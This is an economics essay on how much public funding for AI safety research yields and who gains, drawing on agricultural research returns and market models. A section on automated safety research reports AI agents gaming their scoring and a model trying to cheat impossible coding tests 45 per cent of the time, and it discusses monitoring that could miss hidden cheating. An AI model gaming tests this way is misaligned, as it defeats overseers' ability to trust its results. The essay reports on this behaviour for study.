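*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides outside testers' access into access to the model, information about it, and time. A tester might have a week to send questions to a finished product, or several months to examine its internal calculations and earlier versions. A tester with only the week could measure how often the model misbehaves, but would struggle to find out why or to show that it contains no backdoor.

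Companies and testers report inconsistently on how much access testers get, so it is hard to measure how much research a lack of access prevents. Access also differs between public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its staff have priority access to the leading models, while a university without an access agreement may have to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Chen and colleagues did most of their experiments on small open-weight models, which a university could also have used, then repeated the work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic could provide. A funder can make access a condition of support only if it has something the developer wants.

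A method that works on a small open model must still be built into products. In MATS's interviews, frontier developers described research and implementation as separate jobs. The implementation team has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or stating facts correctly. MATS concludes that people outside the companies can't study this work. Developers usually fill implementation jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems.

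Suppose universities produce 20 promising methods a year, and developers' teams have time to try five. Doubling the grants would produce 40 methods, but developers would still try only five. The extra 20 would give them a wider choice but would be worth much less than the first 20. A smaller grant to test the best methods for side effects, or to place their inventors in a developer's team for a few months, might do more than doubling the grants.

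### Valid tests and expert judges

Researchers need tests to show whether a method works, and good tests wear out. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) describe a test score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + systematic bias + random error / validity

A developer might bias the results by training its model on the test questions. *Validity* is how well the questions separate one leading model from another. If it falls by half, the typical random error doubles. A question separates models best when it is about as hard as the leading models can manage and has not leaked into their training data. As models improve, they all answer the easier questions correctly, and only the hardest ones remain informative. AI systems outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, about 18 months after its release.

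Writing new questions that are hard for leading AI models requires people who know their own profession, understand how the models fail and can design a test. Esposito and Zhang argue that thousands of less expert people cannot replace them, because they mostly write questions the models can already answer.

As with other safety research, a company that pays for a good test receives only part of the benefit. If it received a quarter, it would stop spending when the last dollar still brought $4 of benefit to society, so public money for tests could have a high marginal return. But the quarter is an invented figure, and Esposito and Zhang treat the true share as an open question.

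Their evidence of scarcity comes from the pay of more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who train and evaluate AI through a company called micro1. On average, they earned 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 per cent for the most difficult tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. The difference suggests that companies will pay extra for rare judgement. But the data come from one company and are not specific to safety tests, and some of the premium may compensate people for irregular work.

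Esposito and Zhang recommend that public bodies keep the test questions they are using secret but publish how they choose questions and judges. This would protect the tests from leaks but make them less of a public good.

### Agreement on what to study

Extra money also achieves less when nobody can tell which projects deserve it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British institute, lists choosing between research directions among the tasks that people find hard to judge. It points out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, an invisible medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence. Physicists could correct that mistake by experiment, but safety researchers may not get that chance if the first clear evidence of a mistake is a disaster.

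The people MATS interviewed considered "research taste", the ability to recognise promising directions, perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Two of the AI researchers interviewed about automating AI research expected AI to generate ideas easily and thought the difficult part would be separating good ideas from bad ones.

Researchers may be slow to change topics even when a funder knows what it wants. *The Elasticity of Science* used NIH data to study how scientists responded to grants for particular topics, and found that it took a substantial amount of money to persuade a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic. The targeted grants may have more than made up for this cost by attracting more productive scientists. A safety programme could likewise pay a lot to bring in each established researcher but get better work in return.

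### When extra money raises pay

If the number of researchers cannot grow, extra money for hiring them can only raise their pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from a simple identity:

spending = number of researchers × average pay

The table shows what this would mean for a 10 per cent increase in spending if all the money went on researchers. The figures are approximate.

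| Extra researchers attracted by 1 per cent higher pay | Rise in pay | Rise in research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | None |
| 0.5% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant part of increases in US government research spending went into scientists' pay. He compared spending with wage survey data and found the strongest effects in defence-related fields. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending grew by 11 per cent relative to GDP, raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent.

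Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research policy may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. On that basis, an estimate of $3 million in additional research would fall to between $2 million and $2.3 million. This correction applies to estimates that count spending, such as the 25 cents of other funding that each federal dollar attracts. Estimates that trace spending through to productivity, such as Fieldhouse and Mertens's, don't need it, because money that only raised pay added nothing to productivity and has already lowered the result.

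The effect of an AI safety programme on pay depends on its size relative to the pool of people who can do the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. At $350,000 each, the roughly $215 million of public money would pay for about 600 people. Hiring that many would probably have little effect on pay across AI, where companies do most of the hiring, but it could have a large effect on pay among the much smaller group who can supervise safety projects.

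A public programme increases total safety research if its recruits would otherwise have worked on making models more capable. If they leave developers' safety teams, the programme displaces private safety research. Goolsbee also found this kind of displacement, because government spending raised wages for all firms, including those with no government funding.

Romer considers the objection that research also needs equipment, and that suppliers can make more of it. He replies that the government should then subsidise the equipment directly, and notes that universities spent only 5 to 7 per cent of their research budgets on it. Computing is a much larger share of some AI safety budgets, as the MATS figures show. But more computing helps only if it lets a researcher do more. If every project needs one supervisor and a fixed amount of computing, cheaper computing will not increase the number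 of projects.

Training more researchers addresses the shortage directly, because new people can fill new jobs without existing staff changing employers. Romer proposed grants for universities to train more science and engineering students, and more generous fellowships for postgraduates. But a doctorate takes four to eight years, and in the short run training can worsen the shortage of supervisors, because trainees need supervision too.

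Immigration can increase the supply of researchers faster. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American science and engineering doctorates awarded each year to US citizens grew from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number awarded to foreigners doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000. Romer takes this as evidence that foreign students respond more strongly than Americans to new opportunities. About half of MATS's trainees come from abroad, so visa rules may affect the supply of safety researchers as much as training budgets do.

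### Whether AI systems are easing the shortage

The cheapest additional researcher may soon be an AI system. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten known failures in AI models:

- telling users what they want to hear
- complying with disguised harmful requests
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making unsupported claims
- social bias
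- revealing private information
- gaming a goal instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents shared their results. The score measured how much of the original model's gap to a perfect result the method had closed, averaged over three to five tests. Chen and colleagues used an average that falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

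On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

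The agents were also much cheaper. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. One human researcher at $150 an hour cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test their ideas and then improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also passing the check on the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The human researchers may not represent the strongest people in the field. The study covers only failures that existing tests can measure, and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through further extensive training.

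In another experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that agents may not need an experienced researcher to choose a direction for them on problems of this kind. But both groups of agents had read the same research by people, so the result does not show that human ideas are unnecessary.

The agents also made progress on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training examples for the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 per cent. The audit covered only the ten failures, so it does not show that the agent could replace the rest of Anthropic's safety work.

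The results suggest that AI can already do some of the work of proposing and trying out methods. For this reason, MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They also reported that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code. Automation may therefore make experienced people more valuable.

Chen and colleagues' method also increases the need for good tests. When the agents worked on only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others, so each failure needed several tests. People will have to replace the tests as models improve.

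### When judging the results becomes the scarce input

Bowkis and colleagues argue that judging automated research will be harder than producing it. They distinguish tasks with clear criteria, such as checking a mathematical proof, from tasks where even experts' judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding whether a powerful new model is safe to release belongs to the second kind. Researchers cannot put the model in a dangerous situation to see what it does, so they must test something else and judge how relevant the result is.

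Researchers must then combine the results, which may share a flaw. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each of three tests has a 10 per cent chance of missing this. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent if the tests are independent, but 10 per cent if they all miss the same cases. Copies of one AI model may make similar mistakes, so a thousand studies by such copies could provide much less evidence than a thousand independent studies.

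Bowkis and colleagues also expect the remaining errors to be harder to find. Developers train AI models to produce work that people approve of, which tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Current models already cut corners on difficult tasks. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating in 2.4 per cent of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers' monitoring could miss better-hidden cheating, though they say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

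Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers would miss more errors in AI research than in human research, but they don't measure how many more. Chen and colleagues' results don't contradict this argument, because their study deliberately chose problems with measurable answers. Reviewers could use scores to eliminate most of the 150 methods for each failure. If an expert instead had to spend two hours on each method, at $150 an hour, checking all 150 would cost $45,000, compared with $960 for the agents that produced them.

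Automation could therefore raise or lower the limit in the $50 million example. If agents took over enough routine work for each of the 40 supervisors to guide two projects, the programme could spend $40 million well instead of $20 million. If each project produced so many doubtful results that it needed two supervisors, the programme could spend only $10 million well. Automation is more likely to raise the limit for research on failures that a test can measure, and to lower it for research on whether a model more capable than any before it is safe to release.

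## How to work out who gains

If a programme gets past these bottlenecks and produces a method that every developer adopts, the split of the gain between developers and everyone else depends largely on how prices change. The $120,000 price in the detector example was an assumption, but economists who evaluate farm research have a standard way to estimate how far a price falls when research makes a product cheaper to supply.

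### A cost cut in a competitive market

Alston, Norton and Pardey (1995), in *Science under Scarcity*, set out the method. Competition forces sellers to pass on part of a cost cut, and the size of that part depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to the price. The calculation uses these terms:

- *PQ* is yearly sales before the research, the price *P* times the quantity *Q*.
- *K* is the fall in the cost of supplying one unit, as a share of the original price.
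- *e* is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price rises by 1 per cent.
- *n* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers purchase more when the price falls by 1 per cent.
- *Z* is the resulting fall in the price, as a share of the original price.

The formulas are:

Z = K × e / (e + n)

buyers' gain = PQ × Z × (1 + 0.5Zn)

sellers' gain = PQ × (K − Z) × (1 + 0.5Zn)

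The first formula comes from setting supply equal to demand. When costs fall, sellers want to supply more at the old price than buyers want to buy, so the price drops until the two amounts match. Each 1 per cent off the price reduces what sellers offer by *e* per cent and increases what buyers want by *n* per cent, which narrows the gap by *e* + *n* percentage points. The gap at the old price was *K* × *e*, and dividing it by *e* + *n* gives the fall in price.

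In a $100 billion market with *K* = 10 per cent, *e* = 2 and *n* = 1, the price falls by 10% × 2 / 3, or about 6.7 per cent. Buyers gain about $6.9 billion a year and sellers about $3.4 billion. Most of the buyers' gain, $6.7 billion, is the saving on what they already bought. The other $0.2 billion comes from buying 6.7 per cent more. Buyers gain half as much, on average, on each of these extra purchases, because some are barely worth making even at the new price.

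The split depends only on the two elasticities. Buyers get *e* / (*e* + *n*) of the total, which is two-thirds here. The table uses the same $100 billion market and the same cost cut, with invented elasticities.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | $10.0 billion |
| 0.5 | 1 | $3.4 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2 | 1 | $6.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
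| 10 | 1 | $9.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2 | 4 | $3.6 billion | $7.1 billion |

Sellers keep the whole gain when they cannot supply more at any price, as in the first row. An AI developer whose chips are all in use is nearly in this position. If a new method saves its engineers time on safety checks, the developer still has the same number of answers to sell, so it has no reason to lower the price. A method that lets the same chips produce more answers would bring the price down. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes a similar limit in its model of the AI market, which allows developers to charge more than their costs even when they compete hard on price.

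Safety research often makes a product better instead of cheaper. Alston and colleagues treat a change in quality as a shift in demand, so the same arithmetic applies. If every buyer values the added safety at 10 per cent of the old price, the price in the main example rises by 3.3 per cent, and buyers are better off by 6.7 per cent of the old price on each unit.

This result requires buyers to notice that the product is safer. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, argues that businesses and governments tend to be cautious customers, while consumers may know much less than the seller about an AI product's risks. If customers cannot see an improvement, the price stays the same and they receive the whole benefit. The developer earns nothing extra, so it may not adopt the improvement if it costs anything.

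The formulas also assume that research cuts the cost of every unit by the same amount. If it instead helps high-cost suppliers most and does nothing for the lowest-cost ones, the total gain falls from $10.3 billion to $5.3 billion under Alston and colleagues' formulas for this case. Buyers still gain $6.9 billion, but sellers as a group lose about $1.6 billion, because the price falls for all of them while costs fall substantially for only some. (Solving the example exactly puts their loss nearer $2 billion.) A free testing tool could have this effect if it saves small companies a lot of work but adds nothing for a large developer that already has its own.

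Who counts as a buyer or a seller depends on where in the supply chain the evaluator measures the gain. If the evaluator measures it where a developer sells to a hospital, the buyers' gain includes the hospital's and its patients'. If the evaluator measures it where patients pay, the hospital, the developer and the chip manufacturer all count as sellers. Alston and colleagues show that the total gain is the same either way. They also point out that the sellers' gain ultimately goes to the owners of whatever is in limited supply, such as land in farming. In AI, part of it may go to chip manufacturers, or to experienced researchers through higher pay.

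### When a few companies sell most of the AI

The analysis so far applies to markets where no seller is large enough to influence the price. But CNAS finds meaningful concentration both among the companies that build AI models and among those that supply chips and data centres.

A hypothetical market shows the effect of having few sellers. Sales start at $100 billion, and research again cuts the unit cost by 10 per cent of the original price. Each seller can supply any amount at the same unit cost, so sellers in a fully competitive market would gain nothing. With only a few equal-sized sellers, each limits its sales because selling more lowers the price. Demand is linear, with an elasticity of 2 at the starting price.

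| Number of sellers | Share of the cost cut passed on | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5.3 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 2 | 67% | $7.1 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 4 | 80% | $8.6 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Very many | 100% | $11.0 billion | None |

With *N* sellers, buyers get *N* / (*N* + 2) of the total gain. The total is larger when there are fewer sellers, because they had been holding back sales worth much more to buyers than they cost to supply, and a cost cut leads them to make some of those sales.

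The split also depends on the shape of the demand curve. If the elasticity stayed at 2 at every price, a single seller would lower its price by 20 cents after a 10-cent cost cut, and buyers would get two-thirds of the gain instead of one-third. An evaluator therefore cannot tell how much of a saving will reach customers just from knowing that a market is concentrated.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that a standard index of concentration in the market for language-model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index adds the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The fall is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized sellers to 4.8. If the model above described this market, the buyers' share of a cost saving would have risen from 52 to 71 per cent.

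Prices have fallen too, but unevenly. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Du estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Du finds no steady decline for the most advanced models, partly because those that reason at length before answering cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that don't. This pattern suggests stronger competition at the cheaper end of the market, but it doesn't show how much of any saving developers keep, since their costs may have fallen faster or slower than their prices.

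A single company may also have exclusive use of a method. Suppose many sellers each charge $1 for something that costs them $1 to supply, and one finds a way to supply it for 90 cents. That seller can charge just under $1, take the whole $100 billion market and earn $10 billion a year, while buyers gain almost nothing. The owner of a genetically modified seed, such as insect-resistant Bt cotton, has some of the same pricing power. Once rivals can copy the method, competition pushes the price down to 90 cents and buyers gain $11 billion a year.

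How the gains are divided over the method's lifetime then depends on how long the owner can keep the method to itself. If rivals catch up after two years, the owner earns $20 billion over ten years and buyers gain $88 billion, before discounting. If they never catch up, the owner earns $100 billion and buyers gain almost nothing. For a publicly funded method, the government can use licences and publication rules to influence how soon rivals catch up.

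### How much innovators have kept

In the main example, sellers kept a third of the gain from a cost cut, but innovators across the American economy have kept a far smaller share. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, concludes that businesses captured only a tiny fraction of the social returns from technological advances. An earlier version, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), puts the share at about 2.2 per cent for 1948 to 2001.

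Nordhaus estimates that innovators initially capture about 7 per cent of an innovation's value, and that their extra profit then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as competitors catch up. If the innovation itself remains equally useful forever, the innovator's share of its present value is:

share = a × r / (r + d)

Here *a* is the share the innovator captures at first, *d* is the yearly rate at which the extra profit shrinks, and *r* is the discount rate. With *a* at 7 per cent, *d* at 20 per cent and *r* at 9 per cent, the innovator keeps 2.2 per cent. If the discount rate is 5 per cent instead, the innovator keeps 1.4 per cent, because more of the present value lies in later years, when the innovator earns little.

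The sellers' third covers a single year and includes gains to every seller that adopts the method and to owners of scarce inputs, whereas Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent includes only innovators' extra profits, over the whole life of their innovations. His measure of social returns also includes growth from ideas that no company paid for, so companies may keep more than 2.2 per cent of the value of their own inventions.

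A frontier developer could well keep a larger share than the average innovator, since it has few competitors. Suppose it initially captured 30 per cent of an innovation's value instead of 7 per cent. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, its lifetime share would be 9.3 per cent if its extra profit from the innovation shrank by 20 per cent a year, and 4.6 per cent if that profit halved each year. To keep most of the value, the developer would need both a very large initial share and a lasting advantage.

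Such an advantage probably lasts longer in some parts of the market than in others. Du's figures are consistent with rapid copying among cheap models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* assumes that customers at the top of the market choose partly on capability, so a better model attracts more of them, but not all. In its formula, a model twice as capable as its only rival, at the same price, wins two-thirds of customers if they care moderately about capability and four-fifths if they care twice as much. CNAS considers it very uncertain how much of the market will go to interchangeable models that are good enough. The larger their share, the sooner the value of a new method will pass to buyers.

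### Bystanders and other countries

The market formulas leave out bystanders, so an evaluator has to add their gains separately and allow for the change in sales. Suppose AI products in the $100 billion market cause $5 billion of harm to bystanders each year, and a new method cuts the harm from each sale by a fifth. If sales stayed the same, the method would prevent $1 billion of harm. But if it also lowers costs as in the main example, sales rise by 6.7 per cent and the net reduction in harm is only about $0.7 billion. If the method lowered costs by the same amount without making the products safer, harm would increase by $0.3 billion.

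To measure gains abroad, Alston and colleagues extend the model to a product that one country exports. The demand elasticity becomes an average of the home and foreign elasticities, weighted by sales. Foreign demand is often more elastic because customers abroad can turn to their own suppliers. Suppose American developers sell half of their $100 billion of services abroad, and the elasticities are 1 at home and 3 abroad. With the same cost cut and supply elasticity as before, the price falls by 5 per cent.

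| Who gains | Gain |
|---|---|
| American buyers | $2.6 billion |
| American sellers | $5.3 billion |
| Rest of the world, net | $2.7 billion |

The figure for the rest of the world is net because foreign buyers gain from the lower price and foreign suppliers lose. About three-quarters of the total stays in the United States. If the British government had paid for the research, Britain would get only part of the $2.7 billion.

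In this example, foreign suppliers cannot use the new method. They can use published safety research, however, so their costs also fall and the price drops further. That helps buyers everywhere but reduces the American developers' gain. Such spillovers can be very large in agriculture. Weltagrarbericht's *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology* cites a 1987 study of twelve commodities by Davis and colleagues, in which spillovers to regions with similar growing conditions accounted for 64 to 82 per cent of the international benefits.

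The same source describes an analysis of 69 wheat research programmes, which found that many countries could use their money better by running smaller programmes that mainly tested varieties developed elsewhere. A country with a small AI budget might likewise do better to test and adapt foreign safety methods than to invent its own, though this works only as long as another country pays to develop them.

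### What taxpayers get back

Taxpayers recover some of the cost of research when it grows the economy and raises tax revenue. Clancy notes that US taxes have averaged about 17 per cent of GDP. At that rate, his $2 to $5.12 of additional GDP per dollar of research would return $0.34 to $0.87 in taxes. Each dollar of research would need to add about $5.90 to GDP to pay for itself.

Clancy thinks research may well pay for itself. He entered Dyèvre's estimate of the productivity gain from government research into a CBO budget tool and found that about $2 billion of extra research would reduce deficits by $7 billion over ten years. But if the higher spending has to continue every year to produce the gain, it costs about $20 billion over the ten years and does not pay for itself in that time. He also quotes Fieldhouse and Mertens, who conclude that non-defence research pays for itself in the long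 run.

That conclusion depends heavily on how long the gains last. In the earlier calculation based on Fieldhouse and Mertens, the gain from a dollar of research faded by 16 per cent a year and had a present value of about $5, so a 17 per cent tax would recover about 84 cents. If the gain faded by 7 per cent a year, its present value would be about $8.70 and the tax would recover $1.48.

A 2025 Congressional Budget Office letter estimates that borrowing to fund a ten-year, $300 billion increase in research would raise deficits by $303 billion in the first decade. But over 30 years, the present value of deficits would be roughly $50 billion to $250 billion lower, depending on the discount rate.

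A year later, Campbell and colleagues estimated that each dollar borrowed for research would increase the present value of deficits over 30 years by $2.32. If the government cut other spending to pay for the research, deficits would still rise by 11 cents per dollar. One reason for the change is that the estimated gain in GDP from a borrowed dollar, adjusted for market risk, fell from $7.00 in the letter to $3.57 in the update.

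Interest costs also changed the result. The letter projected that the additional research would lower interest rates in the long run, but Campbell and colleagues expect faster growth to raise them. The government would then pay more interest as it refinanced its existing debt. Before interest, their estimates imply that the government recovers 35 to 37 cents of each dollar it spends on research, close to the bottom of Clancy's range. In one of their two models, research still reduces deficits, by 20 cents per dollar, when the government cuts other spending to fund it. The extra interest is a cost to the budget, but not all of it is a loss to the country, because part of it goes to American bondholders.

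Advocates have used similar figures to argue against cuts. ITIF's *Twenty Percent Cut to Federal R&D Would Cost the US Economy* (2025) estimates that such a cut would save $620 billion over ten years but lose almost $250 billion in tax revenue, about 40 cents per dollar saved. It puts the loss to the economy at nearly $1 trillion, or about $1.60 per dollar saved. Campbell and colleagues find an effect of less than 50 cents per dollar over ten years, so ITIF's estimate of the lost revenue may be too high.

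AI safety research could return less tax than these estimates suggest, even if it is just as valuable. A patient whose records do not leak is better off but pays no more tax. The government recovers money more directly when it would have paid for the harm itself, for example if a public hospital avoids the cost of dealing with a leak. Tax can also go to a country that did not fund the research. If a British grant improves an American developer's product, much of the tax on the extra profit is likely to go to the US Treasury.

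### From a safety method to a commercial product

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how the gains from a safety method can spread. Companies paid for most of the method's development, so it is only an analogy for publicly funded research.

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one each time. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to behave in ways this model scored highly. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip. The idea built on earlier academic work, including research at the University of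 Texas nearly a decade before that trained simple agents with feedback from people.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it also trained with human feedback, in November 2022.

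For customers who want a model to follow instructions, this improvement is much like a large cost cut, because a smaller model needs less computing for each answer. OpenAI gained new products to sell, but it had published the method, and its competitors adopted it. In 2023, Stanford researchers published a simpler version, direct preference optimisation, which does not need the separate model that predicts people's choices. As more developers used these methods, competition probably passed more of their value on to customers. People who use chatbots for free also gain, although this gain does not appear in sales figures.

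It is unclear whether bystanders have gained. Developers use human feedback to train models to refuse some dangerous requests, which protects people who never use the models, but any harm from speeding up AI would count against that benefit. Nobody has measured the total gain or how it divides among these groups. If a government had paid for the 2017 research, it would have recovered money mainly through taxes, while many users and some competing developers were in other countries.

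### Inspect, a free tool for testing AI

Inspect fits the question better because a public body built it. The UK AI Security Institute released it free, with its source code, in May 2024. A researcher provides a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way to score the results. Inspect runs the test on models from different companies and records what each one did, so a team doesn't have to write new software for every test.

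Several organisations outside the British government use Inspect. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, moved to it from Vivaria, a system METR had built. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, announced its switch in *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024). The British institute also maintains a public collection of tests for Inspect with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute in Canada. METR's switch is particularly good evidence that the tool is valuable, since switching takes work and METR already had an alternative, but it does not show how large the saving is.

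Suppose Inspect saves 40 outside organisations half an engineer's time each. At the Institute for Progress's figure for technical staff, that half is worth $175,000 a year, so the total saving is $7 million a year. If half of the organisations would otherwise have used another free tool that suited them just as well, only $3.5 million of the saving is due to Inspect. If one in eight of the organisations is British, Britain's share of that is about $0.4 million.

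Suppose also that the institute employs eight engineers to develop Inspect, at a cost of $2.8 million a year. The savings to outside users worldwide would then exceed that cost, but the savings to those in Britain would cover only about 16 per cent of it. However, the institute needs testing software for its own work, so most of the $2.8 million is not a cost of sharing the software. If supporting outside users takes one of the eight engineers, sharing costs $350,000 a year, which the savings to other British organisations would cover. Outside users also write tests that the institute can run, which saves British taxpayers the cost of writing them.

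## Who gained from public agricultural research

Economists have measured the returns to farm research since the 1950s, longer than for any other kind of public research. Crop prices and harvests are public, so economists can estimate how much of the gain went to farmers, seed companies and people who buy food. A few studies also cover the people who were made worse off.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines of maize, yields more than the older varieties, which farmers had improved by saving seed from their best ears. In *Research Costs and Social Returns*, Griliches (1958) made the first formal estimate of a return to farm research by comparing the gains from hybrid corn with all public and private spending on its development since 1910.

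He valued the gain by estimating what the United States would lose without hybrid corn. He took its yield advantage to be about 15 per cent, so losing it would mean less corn at a higher price. He calculated the loss for two extreme cases, one in which farmers can supply any amount at the same unit cost and one in which they can't change the amount they supply at all. He used the constant-cost case, which gives the lower figure. That case assumes that farmers earn no surplus and buyers receive the whole gain, so the study estimates the size of the gain but not how farmers and consumers divided it.

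The table shows his totals in 1955 dollars. He added interest at 10 per cent a year to past costs and gains, and subtracted the extra cost of hybrid seed from the gains.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research costs up to 1955, with interest | $131 million |
| Net gains up to 1955, with interest | $6,542 million |
| Net gain in each later year | $248 million |

These totals produce the famous figure of about 700 per cent. Griliches treated the accumulated past gains as a fund that pays 10 per cent interest, or $654 million a year. Adding the $248 million gives $902 million a year, which is 689 per cent of the $131 million research cost.

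Griliches's figure of about 700 per cent is a benefit-cost ratio in another form. It is not an internal rate of return, because he chose the 10 per cent interest rate in advance instead of solving for the rate at which benefits equal costs. At 10 per cent, a gain of $248 million a year forever is worth $2,480 million, so past and future gains together come to $9,022 million, or 69 times the cost. Ten per cent of 69 is 6.9, or about 700 per cent.

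The internal rate of return was between 35 and 40 per cent a year. *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth* (Diamond 2004) gives it as 40 per cent. Griliches disliked this measure. At 40 per cent interest, a dollar spent in 1910 counts as a cost of about $2,300 by 1933, compared with about $9 at 10 per cent. He preferred to use the return the public could have earned on another investment.

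Hybrid corn was also an unusually successful project. Its benefits were 69 times its cost, enough to cover that cost and 68 equally expensive projects that produced nothing, so its return is weak evidence of what a typical project returns.

Seed companies gained too, because the offspring of hybrid plants lose much of the yield advantage and farmers have to buy new seed every year. Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* calls it a myth that the benefits were purely social. The US Department of Agriculture promoted hybrid seed under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company, Pioneer Hi-Bred. According to Sutch's *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, Wallace kept a financial interest in the company while Secretary of Agriculture. Any of the extra seed cost that was profit for companies like Pioneer was a gain to them rather than a cost to the country.

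### Why the published returns were too high

Most later studies of farm research report an internal rate of return. Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014), in *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, collected 2,242 evaluations from 372 studies published between 1958 and 2011. The median reported return was 39 per cent a year, which they recalculated as 9.8 per cent.

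An earlier working paper, *Recalibrating the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural R&D* (Rao, Hurley and Pardey, 2012), shows why they distrusted the published figures. They calculated what the $4.1 billion that American public bodies spent on farm research in 2000 would become if it grew for 50 years at 43 per cent a year, the median rate of return in their data at the time. The result was $240 quadrillion, more than 1,600 times projected world output in 2050. The median benefit-cost ratio in the same literature, 11, implies a much more believable gain of about $45 billion.

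The internal rate of return misleads because readers take it for an interest rate. A hypothetical project that costs $100 and brings in $50 a year for 30 years has an internal rate of return of 50 per cent. A bank account that paid 50 per cent would turn $100 into about $19 million over the same period. The project could match this only if people reinvested each year's $50 at 50 per cent, but a family that saves money on food has no such investment available.

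If people can earn 5 per cent instead, the yearly payments grow to about $3,300 by the end. An investment that turns $100 into $3,300 in 30 years has grown by 12.4 per cent a year. This is the *modified internal rate of return*, the measure that Hurley and colleagues used. When the same discount rate applies to costs and benefits, it follows directly from the benefit-cost ratio:

modified rate = (1 + r) × B^(1/T) − 1

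Here *r* is the discount rate, *B* is the benefit-cost ratio and *T* is the number of years. The invented project has a benefit-cost ratio of 7.7, and 1.05 × 7.7^(1/30) − 1 is again 12.4 per cent.

The modified rate summarises the same costs and benefits in a different way, so the fall from 39 to 9.8 per cent doesn't mean that farm research was worth only a quarter of what economists had thought. Hurley and colleagues still consider 9.8 per cent high enough to question why many countries are scaling back public farm research. Their figure is approximate because most studies did not publish yearly costs and benefits, so they had to infer a pattern of growth, stability and decline that fitted each study's reported results.

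The modified rate also depends on the discount rate and period. In *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D*, Rao, Hurley and Pardey used a larger set of 492 studies, a discount rate of 10 per cent and a period of 30 years. The median modified rate was 16.4 per cent and the median benefit-cost ratio was 5.4. The same ratio over 15 years would give a modified rate of 23 per cent. The benefit-cost ratio is easier to use for comparing programmes, as long as its discount rate is reported with it.

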